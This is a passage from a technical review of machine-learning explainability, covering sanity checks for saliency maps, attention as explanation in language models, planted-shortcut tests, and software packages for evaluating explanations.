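In the plain gradient, $V_i$ is negative as often as it is positive, so the contributions cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation discards the negative contributions. The rest all point in the direction of $y$, so they add up to a faint copy of the patch, and the patches together form a copy of the image. Choosing a different class changes the individual $V_i$, but the positive contributions still add up to the same patch.

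The filters' small size also matters, because small patches take fewer filters to redraw accurately. Nie and colleagues calculated that about a thousand filters are enough to redraw 3-by-3 patches of a colour image with an error below 0.1.

The proof doesn't apply directly to trained networks, whose weights aren't random. But Nie and colleagues saw much the same thing in a trained VGG-16, another image classifier. Given a photograph of a tabby cat, guided backpropagation produced almost the same map for randomly chosen classes as for the top one, while the plain gradient's map changed a lot. This seems more serious than the result for random weights, because many people want to know why a trained network answered "cat" and not "dog".

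### The same fault in other methods

Several other methods also change the rules of the backward pass. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), for example, distributes the output score backward through the network according to each unit's contribution. One common version passes back only positive contributions. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) showed in *When Explanations Lie* why this version's explanations become insensitive to the class being explained.

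Each layer of the backward pass multiplies the scores by a matrix with no negative entries. Suppose the matrix is the same at every layer, and two classes start from entirely different directions:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{cat} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{dog} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The cosine similarity between the cat and dog scores is 0 at the start, 0.8 after one layer, 0.976 after two and 0.997 after three, when the scores are $(14, 13)$ for the cat and $(13, 14)$ for the dog. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, a long product of such matrices ends up pointing in a single direction. The top layers can then change only the overall size of the scores, which the software removes when it rescales the map.

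"When Explanations Lie: Why Many Modified BP Attributions Fail" tested a small network, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, using 200 images for each. Deep Taylor decomposition, PatternAttribution, Excitation BP, Deconvnet, RectGrad, guided backpropagation and the usual versions of LRP all failed the randomization test. For a picture of a cat and a dog, the positive-only version of LRP gave nearly the same map for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". Among the methods that modify the backpropagation rules, only DeepLIFT passed, apart from a form of LRP that is equivalent to gradient times input in these networks.

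DeepLIFT also tracks positive and negative contributions separately, but the two influence each other as they pass back through the layers. When Sixt and colleagues removed that mixing, DeepLIFT failed too. This is good evidence for their explanation, because they changed one part of a working method and produced the predicted fault. Guided backpropagation fails for a different reason. Its extra ReLU means the backward pass isn't a simple product of matrices, so the account by Nie and colleagues fits it better.

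Sixt and colleagues also asked why so few people had noticed. Most photographs in the standard datasets show a single object, so nobody sees that the map would be the same for another class. When a map looks odd, people can easily blame the network, as participants did with the altered plots in Kaur and colleagues' survey. The fault may not matter much for some uses, such as brain scans of patients with Alzheimer's disease, where low-level features can predict the disease and there may be no evidence for a competing class.

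### Whether the tests were fair

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the results of the first test depend on the task as well as the saliency method. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a trained network should respond to the digit, and a random one probably will too. Their saliency maps could therefore be similar and both be correct. The task affects both the model and the images, so comparing maps on one natural task can't isolate the effect of the model.

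To separate the two, they designed tasks in which the right answer depended on only part of the image. In one, they added a random shape to some MNIST digits and trained one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the shape. In another, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object from a particular group of classes. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted the relevant object, and their maps looked different from those of a random network.

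This evidence weakens the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model, but it is limited. Yona and Greenfeld judged example maps by eye, which Adebayo and colleagues had warned against. They also compared a trained network with a fully random one, whose lower layers differ as well, so guided backpropagation could pass that test and still ignore the top layers. Yona and Greenfeld didn't dispute that an explanation should depend on the model, but they thought the randomization test might be too weak to choose between methods.

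Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raised a different problem in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*: the similarity measures reward noise. For two patches $A$ and $B$, SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the patches' variances, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C_2$ is a constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, $\sigma_{AB}$ is zero and the factor is close to zero. A program that ignored the model and drew random dots would therefore get an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks look a lot like noise, so part of the plain gradient's success may have come from its speckle.

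Their other objection is that a network with random top layers keeps much of its old behaviour. If the untouched lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomization. In networks such as ResNet, shortcuts carry signals past the randomized layer, so the class scores may hardly change.

Strong activations also tend to stay important after the weights above them are randomized. According to a theorem in the paper, if one group of units is ten times as active as another group of the same size, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more to a higher unit with random weights. We would therefore expect a good method to produce somewhat similar maps before and after randomization.

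Binder and colleagues compared the randomization scores with an occlusion test on 1,000 ImageNet images. They blurred the 30 regions each method ranked highest and measured how far the model's prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did clearly better than the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. This ranking was nearly the reverse of the one from the randomization tests. But blurring an image mostly removes edges and texture, so the occlusion test may favour any method that marks edges, whether or not its map reflects the class. Binder and colleagues say occlusion is an imperfect criterion because different ways of altering the image give different results.

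Researchers on both sides had worked on the methods in dispute. Five of the six researchers on that paper had helped create LRP, which had failed the test, and Sundararajan and Taly had created integrated gradients. Been Kim, one of Adebayo's colleagues, had worked on SmoothGrad, which changed as it should when the labels were shuffled. These ties don't make their mathematics wrong, and the theorem about noise is hard to dispute.

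Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether randomization changes a method's maps at all, not to rank the methods that pass. This seems the best reading of the evidence. A map that stays the same when the class or the top layer changes can't explain why the network chose that class, but a map that changes completely may just be noisy.

### A test that became a target

Some researchers responded by designing methods to pass the randomization tests. Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, computed gradient times input for every class and compared the scores at each pixel. A pixel stays in the map for the chosen class only if its score for that class is positive and higher than for any other class, or negative and lower than for any other class.

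In a random network with $k$ classes, each class is equally likely to win a pixel, so a pixel goes blank with probability $1 - 1/k$. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, about 99.9% of the map goes blank, so the method passes the randomization test almost automatically. Gupta and Arora also gave a theoretical argument that a useful part of the map survives in a trained network. But passing the test doesn't show that the surviving pixels are the ones that mattered.

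Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2021) likewise said their saliency method, CAMERAS, gave sharper maps while "preserving the map sanity". In the 2023 published version of their paper, Binder and colleagues warned that tuning a method on the randomization test could lead researchers to select noisier explanations.

There is still no complete theory of why methods with modified backward passes give readable pictures that don't change when the model's weights are randomized. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that existing theories explain individual cases but give no common account of them.

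### What shared code did for the criticism

Public software also helped researchers who criticized saliency methods. Adebayo and colleagues thanked Google's PAIR team for open-source implementations of the methods they tested, and they used a version of Inception v3 that anyone could download. Sixt and colleagues took most of their methods from iNNvestigate and DeepLIFT's own package, and added support for networks like ResNet. Their experiments took about a day on one machine with two graphics cards. Without those packages, they would have had to write and check about a dozen methods themselves, and readers might have blamed a method's failure on errors in their code.

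Other researchers repeated the tests fairly soon. Sundararajan and Taly had replied to the workshop paper by June 2018. Gupta and Arora ran the weight test on VGG-19 in May 2019, seven months after the full paper, and Sixt and colleagues published their larger comparison that December.

The most useful replication was probably the one by Sixt and colleagues, who noticed that their maps for guided backpropagation didn't match the published ones. They confirmed that a bug in the original implementation had kept the maps identical even when the early layers were random. In the notes to the replication code for *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo now says that guided backpropagation ignores the weights of the higher layers but that its maps do become distorted when the lower layers are random. This correction left the main finding intact but refuted the claim that the method was completely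 independent of the model.

The corrected bug may also have contributed to one of the paper's most alarming results. Adebayo and colleagues had trained a network to estimate children's bone age from X-rays, and guided backpropagation gave virtually indistinguishable maps for the trained network and a completely random one.

Not all of this work depended on shared code. Nie and colleagues based their explanation on a proof, and Yona and Greenfeld based their objections on new tasks rather than new software. The weight test is simple to program for anyone who already has a saliency method running. MATLAB Deep Learning's *Compare Gradient Attribution Maps* includes the test in a worked example with three methods, including guided backpropagation, so a user who copies the example gets the test along with the maps.

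## Highlighted words and attention displays in language processing

Saliency maps of text have only a few dozen words to colour, but they need an extra step compared with saliency maps of images. A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one by an embedding, a list of often several hundred numbers. Gradient methods score every number in the list, and the software has to turn those scores into one colour for each token.

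### From a list of scores to one colour

Let $x_i$ be the embedding of token $i$, with $d$ numbers, and let $g_i$ be the gradient of the model's output with respect to it. Researchers have used at least four ways to get a single score:

$$\text{L1} = \sum_k |g_{ik}|, \qquad \text{L2} = \sqrt{\sum_k g_{ik}^2}, \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_k g_{ik}, \qquad \text{dot product} = \sum_k g_{ik}\,x_{ik}$$

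Suppose the embeddings have only two numbers, and a model scores how negative the phrase "dull plot" is.

| | "dull" | "plot" |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | $(2, 1)$ | $(1, 3)$ |
| Gradient | $(3, -4)$ | $(1, 2)$ |
| L1 norm | 7 | 3 |
| L2 norm | 5 | about 2.2 |
| Mean | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Dot product | 2 | 7 |

For the same model and gradients, both norms rank "dull" above "plot", while the mean and the dot product rank "plot" higher. The mean also counts "dull" as evidence against a negative rating, while the dot product counts it as evidence for one.

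*The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) explains part of the difference between ways of reducing a word's gradient to a single score. The norm of the gradient measures how sensitive the output is to the word, while the dot product of the gradient and the word's embedding estimates the word's contribution to the output. The mean of the gradient is harder to defend because it tracks how the output would respond if every number in the embedding rose by the same amount, which doesn't correspond to any particular change of word.

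A norm is never negative, so a map based on norms can't show that a word counted against the prediction. Norms also break the completeness of integrated gradients. If a word's scores are 3 and −3, their sum is 0, which keeps the total correct, but their L2 norm is about 4.2. Kokhlikyan and colleagues avoided this in their test on BERT by summing the scores.

The software may also have to combine the scores for pieces of words. *Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that splits "Explanation" into "Expl" and "anation", and describes the whole process of combining scores as fundamental but often overlooked.

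### AllenNLP Interpret

*AllenNLP Interpret* (Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues, 2019) applied the L2 norm to every saliency map, so its users did not have to choose a norm themselves. The team built the toolkit because existing code made it hard to apply explanation methods to new language models, which they said hindered adoption. Most packages handled images, or worked with only one model or task. They concluded that developers rarely used explanations and so lacked a robust understanding of their own systems, but they gave no figures.

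The toolkit launched with five methods. Three produce saliency maps: the plain gradient, integrated gradients with a baseline of all-zero embeddings, and SmoothGrad, which adds noise to the embeddings. The other two alter the text. HotFlip uses the gradient to find word swaps that change the prediction, and input reduction repeatedly deletes the word with the smallest gradient as long as the prediction stays the same.

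Anyone could try these methods in a browser. In one demo, BERT predicted the missing word in "The ___ rushed to the emergency room to see her patient". It gave "nurse" a probability of 47.1% and "doctor" 10.0%, and the saliency map highlighted "her" and "emergency". In another, HotFlip changed the end of a film review from "recommend it to anyone" to "recommend it to inadequate", and the model's prediction switched from positive to negative.

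The switched verdict is stronger evidence than the highlighted "her" because it is the model's actual output on the altered text. The highlight is only a hypothesis until someone replaces the word and looks at the new probabilities. However, HotFlip and input reduction often test the model on nonsense that nobody would write.

The toolkit saved users a lot of work. Those whose task was in the demos could switch to their own model by changing one line of code, and adding SmoothGrad took about ten lines on top of the plain gradient. AllenNLP's page for the toolkit offered the demos, tutorials and code in one place. Some of the same researchers later showed, in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (Wang, Tuyls and colleagues, 2020), that it is easy to manipulate a model so that gradient explanations of it are misleading.

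### Attention displays

Attention weights are cheaper still, because the model computes them anyway. In a typical text classifier of the late 2010s, a network called an LSTM reads the text and produces a hidden state $h_t$ for each word $t$. An attention component gives each word a weight $\alpha_t$, and the weights add up to 1. The last layer sees only the weighted sum

$$h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$$

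To draw a heatmap, the software only has to colour each word by its attention weight $\alpha_t$. This requires no baseline, altered copies of the input or backward pass. Attention already gives one positive number per word, so the user doesn't have to reduce a list of scores for each word to a single value.

Transformers such as BERT and GPT-2 have many attention components, called heads, which produce too many displays to examine easily. BERT-Large has 24 layers of 16 heads, so it produces 384 attention patterns for every input. In *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*, Vig (2019) presented BertViz, a free tool that shows all the heads as thumbnails, draws lines between words for selected heads, and traces a weight back to individual neurons. In one example from GPT-2, a head linked "She" strongly to "nurse" and "He" more to "doctor". Vig suggested that the tool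 had identified a potential source of gender bias. Users couldn't alter the head in BertViz to test whether GPT-2's output would change, and Vig left such interventions to future work.

An earlier paper on the tool, *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models* (Vig, April 2019), recommended attention as an aid to interpreting a model's decisions. The June paper added a clause in its introduction saying that attention's value for explaining individual predictions may be limited, and cited *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019).

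Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann (2019) warned in *exBERT* that people who rely on attention alone can reach faulty interpretations, so their tool paired the attention display with a search for the 50 most similar cases in a grammatically labelled text, *The Wizard of Oz*. In their main example, BERT processed a sentence about a girl who went to a pub "to escape the din of her city", with the word "escape" hidden. The heads of one layer together linked the hidden verb to its object, "din". A search with the six heads that attended most to "din" mostly returned objects of prepositions, although a user of the display would naturally credit those six with the link. A pair of heads that included only one of the six came closer to the right pattern.

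### Jain and Wallace's experiments

Jain and Wallace asked whether the words with the highest attention weights are responsible for a model's prediction. They trained LSTM models on ten kinds of data, including film reviews, news stories, hospital discharge notes and questions about a text, and ran three experiments.

"Attention is not Explanation" first compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient and the change in output when the word is left out. It measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Attention's average agreement ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 with the gradient and from 0.05 to 0.44 with leaving words out. These two measures generally agreed better with each other than either did with attention.

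Jain and Wallace acknowledged that neither measure is the ground truth, and that many irrelevant words could add noise to $\tau$. As a control, they replaced the LSTM with a simple network that processes each word separately, and agreement with the gradient rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. Noise from irrelevant words should have affected both networks, so it probably isn't the main reason for the LSTM's low scores.

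The next experiment shuffled the attention weights among the words 100 times for each text and recorded the median change in the output. This change was often tiny, even when the original weights were concentrated on a few words. In one negative film review, attention highlighted "waste", yet the median change after shuffling was only 0.006.

Finally, they searched for weights $\tilde\alpha$ as different as possible from the original $\alpha$ that left the prediction $\hat y$ almost unchanged:

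$$\text{maximise } \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde\alpha, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\hat y(\tilde\alpha) - \hat y(\alpha)| \le 0.01$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) between two sets of attention weights is 0 if they are identical and about 0.69 if they have no overlap. For many texts, the search found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to that maximum. For one review, it found weights that highlighted "was" instead of "waste" and gave the same prediction. The main exception was notes the model had classified as showing diabetes. A few words probably determine that classification, and moving attention away from them changed the output.

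The likely reason is that an LSTM's hidden states mix information from the whole text. If every $h_t$ were the same, changing the weights would not change the weighted sum. Bastings and Filippova describe later work that found LSTM hidden states to be very similar. A high weight on "waste" therefore means the model used the hidden state at that position, which may contain much of the rest of the review.

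### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace within six months in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the weak correlations convincing but objected to the alternative weights. A model's attention component is trained together with its other layers, but Jain and Wallace had detached it and chosen new weights separately for each text. An average film review in their data has 179 tokens and the output is one number, so many sets of weights can be expected to lead to the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter saw attention as one possible explanation, which finding a second would not make false.

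In "Attention is not not Explanation," Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of whether attention can explain a model's predictions. One test retrained the model with the same attention weight on every word. On two sets of news data, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, barely changed, falling from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. Attention can't explain much in a model that doesn't need it, so they dropped both datasets. On the diabetes data, F1 fell more, from 0.775 to 0.706.

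Another test used eight models that differed only in their random starting weights. Attention barely varied between models on short film reviews but varied a lot for patients without diabetes. That variation makes Jain and Wallace's alternative attention weights for those patients less striking.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained a complete model to imitate the original's predictions while attending to different words. For each text, it minimised

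$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where $a$ is the new model and $b$ the original, TVD is the difference between their predictions, KL is the difference between their attention weights, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Such models exist. On long film reviews, one matched the original's F1 score with an average JSD of 0.405. But the trade-off was less favourable than Jain and Wallace's search had suggested, because one model now had to produce all the weights.

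The remaining test measured how well a simpler network that processes each word separately could learn the task when given fixed attention weights.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
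| Model trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights worked better than the ones the simple network learned, and they clearly beat the alternative weights except on the anaemia task. This is good evidence that attention picks out useful words. But the LSTM itself may not have relied on those words, so the test doesn't establish that attention is faithful. Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed that the alternative models were a reason for caution for anyone looking for the one true explanation. They thought attention could still provide plausible explanations, though only a study with people could assess their plausibility.

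Jain and Wallace sped up this exchange by releasing their code and putting their plots online, and Wiegreffe and Pinter thanked them for making the experiments quick to reproduce and modify. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) points out that both positions rested mainly on experiments, and most of those experiments used LSTM classifiers. The results may not carry over to transformers, or to translation, where Bastings and Filippova note that equal attention weights damage performance much more.

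### The case for saliency methods

Bastings and Filippova questioned the effort to defend attention as an explanation. They argued that in most of these papers, the reader is a developer who wants to know which input words mattered most for a prediction. Gradient and occlusion methods are designed to measure this. These methods usually follow the whole computation from the input embeddings to the output, while an attention weight describes one point in the middle, where the words' information has already mixed. Researchers even judged attention by how well it matched gradients, when they could have used the gradients directly.

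They also rejected the argument that attention is more convenient, because computing the gradient takes one line in TensorFlow and one extra backward pass. If that is right, convenience can't fully explain why attention heatmaps were so popular. Perhaps it mattered more that the weights already look like an explanation, with one positive number per word, all adding up to 1.

They did not recommend a particular saliency method, and thought the role of attention inside a model was still worth studying. Other researchers kept trying to make attention a better explanation. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists attempts to make the weights sparser, guide them during training, and tie each hidden state more closely to its own word. Researchers also continued to build new displays, such as *AttentionViz* (2023), which maps the patterns of many heads at once in language and image models.

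### Planted shortcuts

Telling people to use saliency methods doesn't help much if the methods disagree. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a film review in which the plain gradient with an L2 norm ranked "eastwood" as the most important token. Gradient times input and LIME ranked the same token lowest, and integrated gradients put it in the middle. A developer who suspected that the model reacted to actors' names could not tell from these rankings whether it did.

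To test which method was right, the researchers added artificial tokens to copies of some training texts and made the label depend on those tokens, so they knew in advance which tokens mattered. In the simplest version, a single token determined the label. In another, a token counted only if a second special token was also present. In the third, the label depended on the order of two tokens. The altered copies made the training data 20% larger.

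The researchers then checked that the models had learned the shortcuts. On new texts with planted tokens, the models were at least 99.7% accurate for every combination of shortcut and dataset, while models trained on the original data did no better than chance. The models trained with the shortcuts must therefore have used the planted tokens, so a faithful method should rank those tokens at the top.

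The next table gives the share of planted tokens that each method ranked in its top two, for short film reviews in which the order of two tokens decided the label. A random ranking would score about 0.1.

| Method and setting | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Gradient times input | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.83 | 0.31 |
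| Integrated gradients, unknown-word or mask token as baseline | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 100 altered copies | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 1,000 altered copies | 0.85 | 0.77 |

The best method for one model was among the worst for the other. For BERT, the L2 norm of the plain gradient scored at least 0.99 in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, even though other researchers had dismissed it because it has no sign. Taking the mean of the same gradients gave much worse results. Bastings and colleagues mention a team that chose the mean based on earlier papers and found a planted token only 12% to 13% of the time.

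Choosing the right setting helped more than adding computing time. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients did no better on BERT with 1,000 steps than gradient times input did with one. The mask token was a better baseline for BERT than zero, and the padding token was a worse one in this case (0.14). For long reviews with an ordered pair, increasing the number of altered copies from 100, Interpreto's default for text, to 1,000 raised LIME's score on BERT from 0.44 to 0.70.

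AllenNLP Interpret's built-in L2 norm was an excellent choice for the plain gradient on BERT but a poor one on LSTMs. Nobody could have known this in 2019, so whether the norm suited a user's model was a matter of luck.

Because the important tokens are planted, this test has a known right answer, unlike most tests of faithfulness. But it only measures whether a method locates those tokens. This favours norms, because the test doesn't penalise methods that can't tell evidence for a label from evidence against it. Each result also comes from a single trained model, and real shortcuts may be less tidy than an artificial token that always decides the label.

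### Toolkits for larger language models

The Language Interpretability Tool (LIT), which produced the "eastwood" maps, displays many kinds of evidence side by side in a browser, including gradient maps, LIME, and attention for every layer and head. In *The Language Interpretability Tool*, Tenney, Wexler and colleagues (2020) wanted to spare users the days of work it can take to switch tools or adapt research code. Jasmijn Bastings helped develop LIT, and two months after the paper appeared, she and Filippova argued against using attention to find important words.

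LIT's most useful feature for checking an explanation is its text editor. In saliency maps for the review "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie", the words "not" and "ultimate" appeared important to a BERT classifier's prediction. When Tenney and colleagues deleted "not", the prediction became strongly positive. When they instead replaced "ultimate" with "worst", it became mildly positive. Both edits, which took a few seconds each, support the maps.

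*ferret* (2022) is software that runs several explanation methods on a transformer and scores each explanation for faithfulness and plausibility. It also supplies datasets in which people have marked the words that justify a label. Researchers can use these markings to assess plausibility but not faithfulness, because a model may reach the same label from other words.

These tools mostly explain a single label. A model that writes text makes a new prediction for every token, and each prediction depends on the prompt and on everything the model has written so far. For a prompt of $n$ tokens and an answer of $m$ tokens, a full explanation contains

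$$nm + \frac{m(m-1)}{2}$$

scores, or 6,225 for a prompt of 100 tokens and an answer of 50. Integrated gradients with 50 steps would need 2,500 gradient computations to produce them.

Inseq can explain a model's generated text in three lines of code. It takes most of its methods from Captum and also offers attention weights as an attribution method, four years after Jain and Wallace's "Attention is not Explanation" challenged that use. It can also explain why the model wrote "he" and not "she" by attributing the difference between the two probabilities. If the user doesn't choose how to combine the attribution scores, Inseq applies a default.

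Sarti and colleagues tried their toolkit, Inseq, on a model that translates from Turkish to English. The Turkish pronoun *o* can mean "he", "she" or "it". They translated 49 sentences of the form "O bir ..." followed by an occupation, and the model wrote "she" in only five. They then tested whether the occupation word got a higher score when the real workforce was further from an even split of men and women. The correlation was 0.25 with the plain gradient and 0.22 with gradient times input, both statistically significant. With integrated gradients it was 0.09 and not significant. All three used the L2 norm, so whether a user found a significant correlation depended only on the choice of method.

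Researchers still examine attention in newer models. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied why language models sometimes use a word after an instruction not to. Where most failures occurred, the model's average attention to "Do not" was no lower in failures than in successes, at 0.006 in both. Average attention to the forbidden word was also similar, at 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes. The paper treats attention weights as a sign of where information can flow, and warns that they don't directly show whether the model uses that information.

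## Software for testing explanations

Captum includes tests for explanations, and by 2022 other packages offered dozens more. If people trusted unfaithful explanations mainly because checking them took too much work, this software should have helped. But users can make the same mistakes in choosing a test as in choosing an explanation method.

Randomization tests show only whether an explanation depends on the model's weights or training labels. Most packaged tests instead score each explanation. These scoring tests fall into four main families.

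### Deletion, infidelity, stability and known answers

Deletion tests remove the features an explanation ranks highest and measure how quickly the model's output falls. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, give a common version, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=1}^{L} \left( f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right) \right\rangle$$

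Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ of the $L$ removals, and the angle brackets stand for the average over all images. Suppose the first three removals take a class probability from 0.9 to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The AOPC for that image is 0.475. If another method's order gives 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, the AOPC is 0.3, because that method ranked the important pixels lower. Insertion tests instead start from a blank image and add the highest-ranked pixels first.

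Infidelity treats the scores as a prediction of how the output will change. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) defines it as

$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[ \left( \sum_i a_i I_i - \left( f(x) - f(x - I) \right) \right)^2 \right]$$

where $I$ is a random change to the input and lower values are better. For $f = 3a - 2b$ at $(1, 2)$, setting both inputs to zero removes $-1$ from the output. The gradient, $(3, -2)$, predicts exactly that. Gradient times input gives $(3, -4)$, which predicts $-5$, so its squared error is 16. Yet gradient times input has made no mistake. Its scores are contributions, and this formula treats them as slopes.

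Stability tests measure how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Max-sensitivity takes the largest difference between the explanation of $x$ and that of any input $y$ within a distance $r$:

$$\max_{\lVert y - x \rVert \le r} \lVert a(y) - a(x) \rVert$$

The paper that proposed this measure acknowledges that an explanation that never changes gets the best possible score, even if it is nonsense.

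The last family uses models for which the tester knows the correct scores $a^*$ and can measure the error directly:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} (a_i - a_i^*)^2$$

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) uses small, hand-built neural networks to test explanations. In one, some features cancel the effect of others. In another, an input of zero matters, as a heart rate of zero would in a medical model, and any method that multiplies by the input will miss its effect. The tests can also catch programming problems, and Lee and colleagues found an implementation discrepancy in a popular attribution library. But the "correct" scores sometimes depend on a convention. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$, integrated gradients and the Shapley value divide the credit differently, so a tester would have to decide in advance which division to treat as correct.

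### Why ROAR retrains the model

A deletion test can grey out thousands of pixels in a photograph to see whether the network's output falls. A fall may mean that those pixels mattered, or only that the altered image is unlike the ordinary photographs the network was trained on.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hooker, Erhan and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 network that classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%, but new networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels still held most of the useful information, so most of the original fall occurred because the first network had not been trained on such images.

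Their alternative, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), has three steps:

1. Run the attribution method on every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10% of pixels with the average colour, and make further versions with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
3. Train new networks from scratch on each version, and measure their accuracy on test images with the same share replaced.

Removing the pixels that a good attribution method ranks as most important should reduce a network's accuracy more than removing random pixels does. Hooker and colleagues compared 18 variants of attribution methods on three collections of photographs. They made 540 modified datasets and trained five networks on each, so few users had the computing power to repeat the comparison.

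The plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random removal, and often did worse. They also didn't beat an edge detector. Adding ordinary SmoothGrad didn't help, but two variants of it did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the scores from each noisy copy of the input before averaging them, and VarGrad takes the variance of the scores. No paper had described SmoothGrad-Squared, but it was the default in SmoothGrad's public code, so people who kept the default got a method that did much better on this test than the one in the SmoothGrad paper.

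One weakness of ROAR is that it tests maps on a retrained network rather than the one they explain. Suppose a network recognises a bird by its beak, and a map correctly marks the beak. Once the beak is removed from the images, a new network can learn to use the feet instead, so the faithful map gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged both the change of model and the redundant features, and tested several levels of removal partly for that reason.

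The ROAR paper's demonstration on artificial data raises a similar doubt. The data had 16 features that shared some noise, and only four carried information about the label. The paper counted a ranking that put the other 12 first as the worst possible. But a linear model can use those 12 to estimate the noise and subtract it, so the original model may well have relied on them. ROAR is therefore better at finding which features carry information about the label than at finding which ones a particular model uses.

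ROAR may also favour smooth maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied it to small photographs. With integrated gradients or guided backpropagation, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels were removed, while Grad-CAM was among the best methods. The researchers suspected that Grad-CAM benefited from its smoothness. When they smoothed the maps from their own method, its results improved to about Grad-CAM's level. A network can probably learn to fill in scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but not a whole missing object.

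### Tests in one line of code

*Quantus* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2022) introduced a package devoted to testing explanations. It offered 27 tests, compared with two each in Captum and AI Explainability 360. Nine measured faithfulness, two were randomization tests, and others covered stability, complexity and whether a map marks the right part of the image. Users can run a deletion test on existing explanations with one line of code.

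That line still contains choices about how the test runs. In the paper's example, the test replaces pixels with black, 28 at a time. Hedström and colleagues warned that results can depend heavily on such settings and showed that changing the replacement value can change the methods' ranking. They added warnings and guidance to the software, more than most explanation packages provided for their own defaults.

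Captum's two tests are infidelity and sensitivity. OpenXAI, also from 2022, combines datasets, trained models, explanation methods and tests with a public leaderboard. One of its tests alters the top-ranked features and checks that the prediction changes, and another alters the remaining features and checks that the prediction stays the same. OpenXAI also generates artificial data with known correct scores. Lee and colleagues object that these scores may not apply to a model that has learned the data imperfectly, so they paired their own data with handmade networks.

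### What the packages test

Le, Nauta and colleagues (2023) surveyed software for testing explanations in *Benchmarking eXplainable AI*. They searched GitHub in December 2022, along with the web and a conference programme, and found 17 toolkits with at least one test. Twelve existed mainly for testing, and the other five were explanation toolkits that included some tests.

The 17 toolkits contained 86 different tests, most of them for the kinds of explanation that were already popular. Fifty-two tests applied to heatmaps and 51 to feature scores, with many covering both. Explanations that use typical examples had two tests, as did decision trees and rules, so anyone who preferred a rule-based explanation would have had trouble showing that it was better. Eleven toolkits supported images and nine supported tables, but only one supported graphs and one supported time series.

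The survey also checked the toolkits against twelve qualities that an explanation should have. No toolkit tested more than six, and eight tested only one. Five qualities, including relevance to the user's needs and how much control the user has, had no test in any toolkit. Software can't easily measure these without people, as Le and colleagues point out for several of them. Only five toolkits included data with known correct explanations.

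Le and colleagues then checked whether different packages give the same result for the same test. They explained one handwritten digit with three methods and computed infidelity with the original research code and three toolkits, all at their default settings. The last column gives the plain gradient's score divided by that of integrated gradients.

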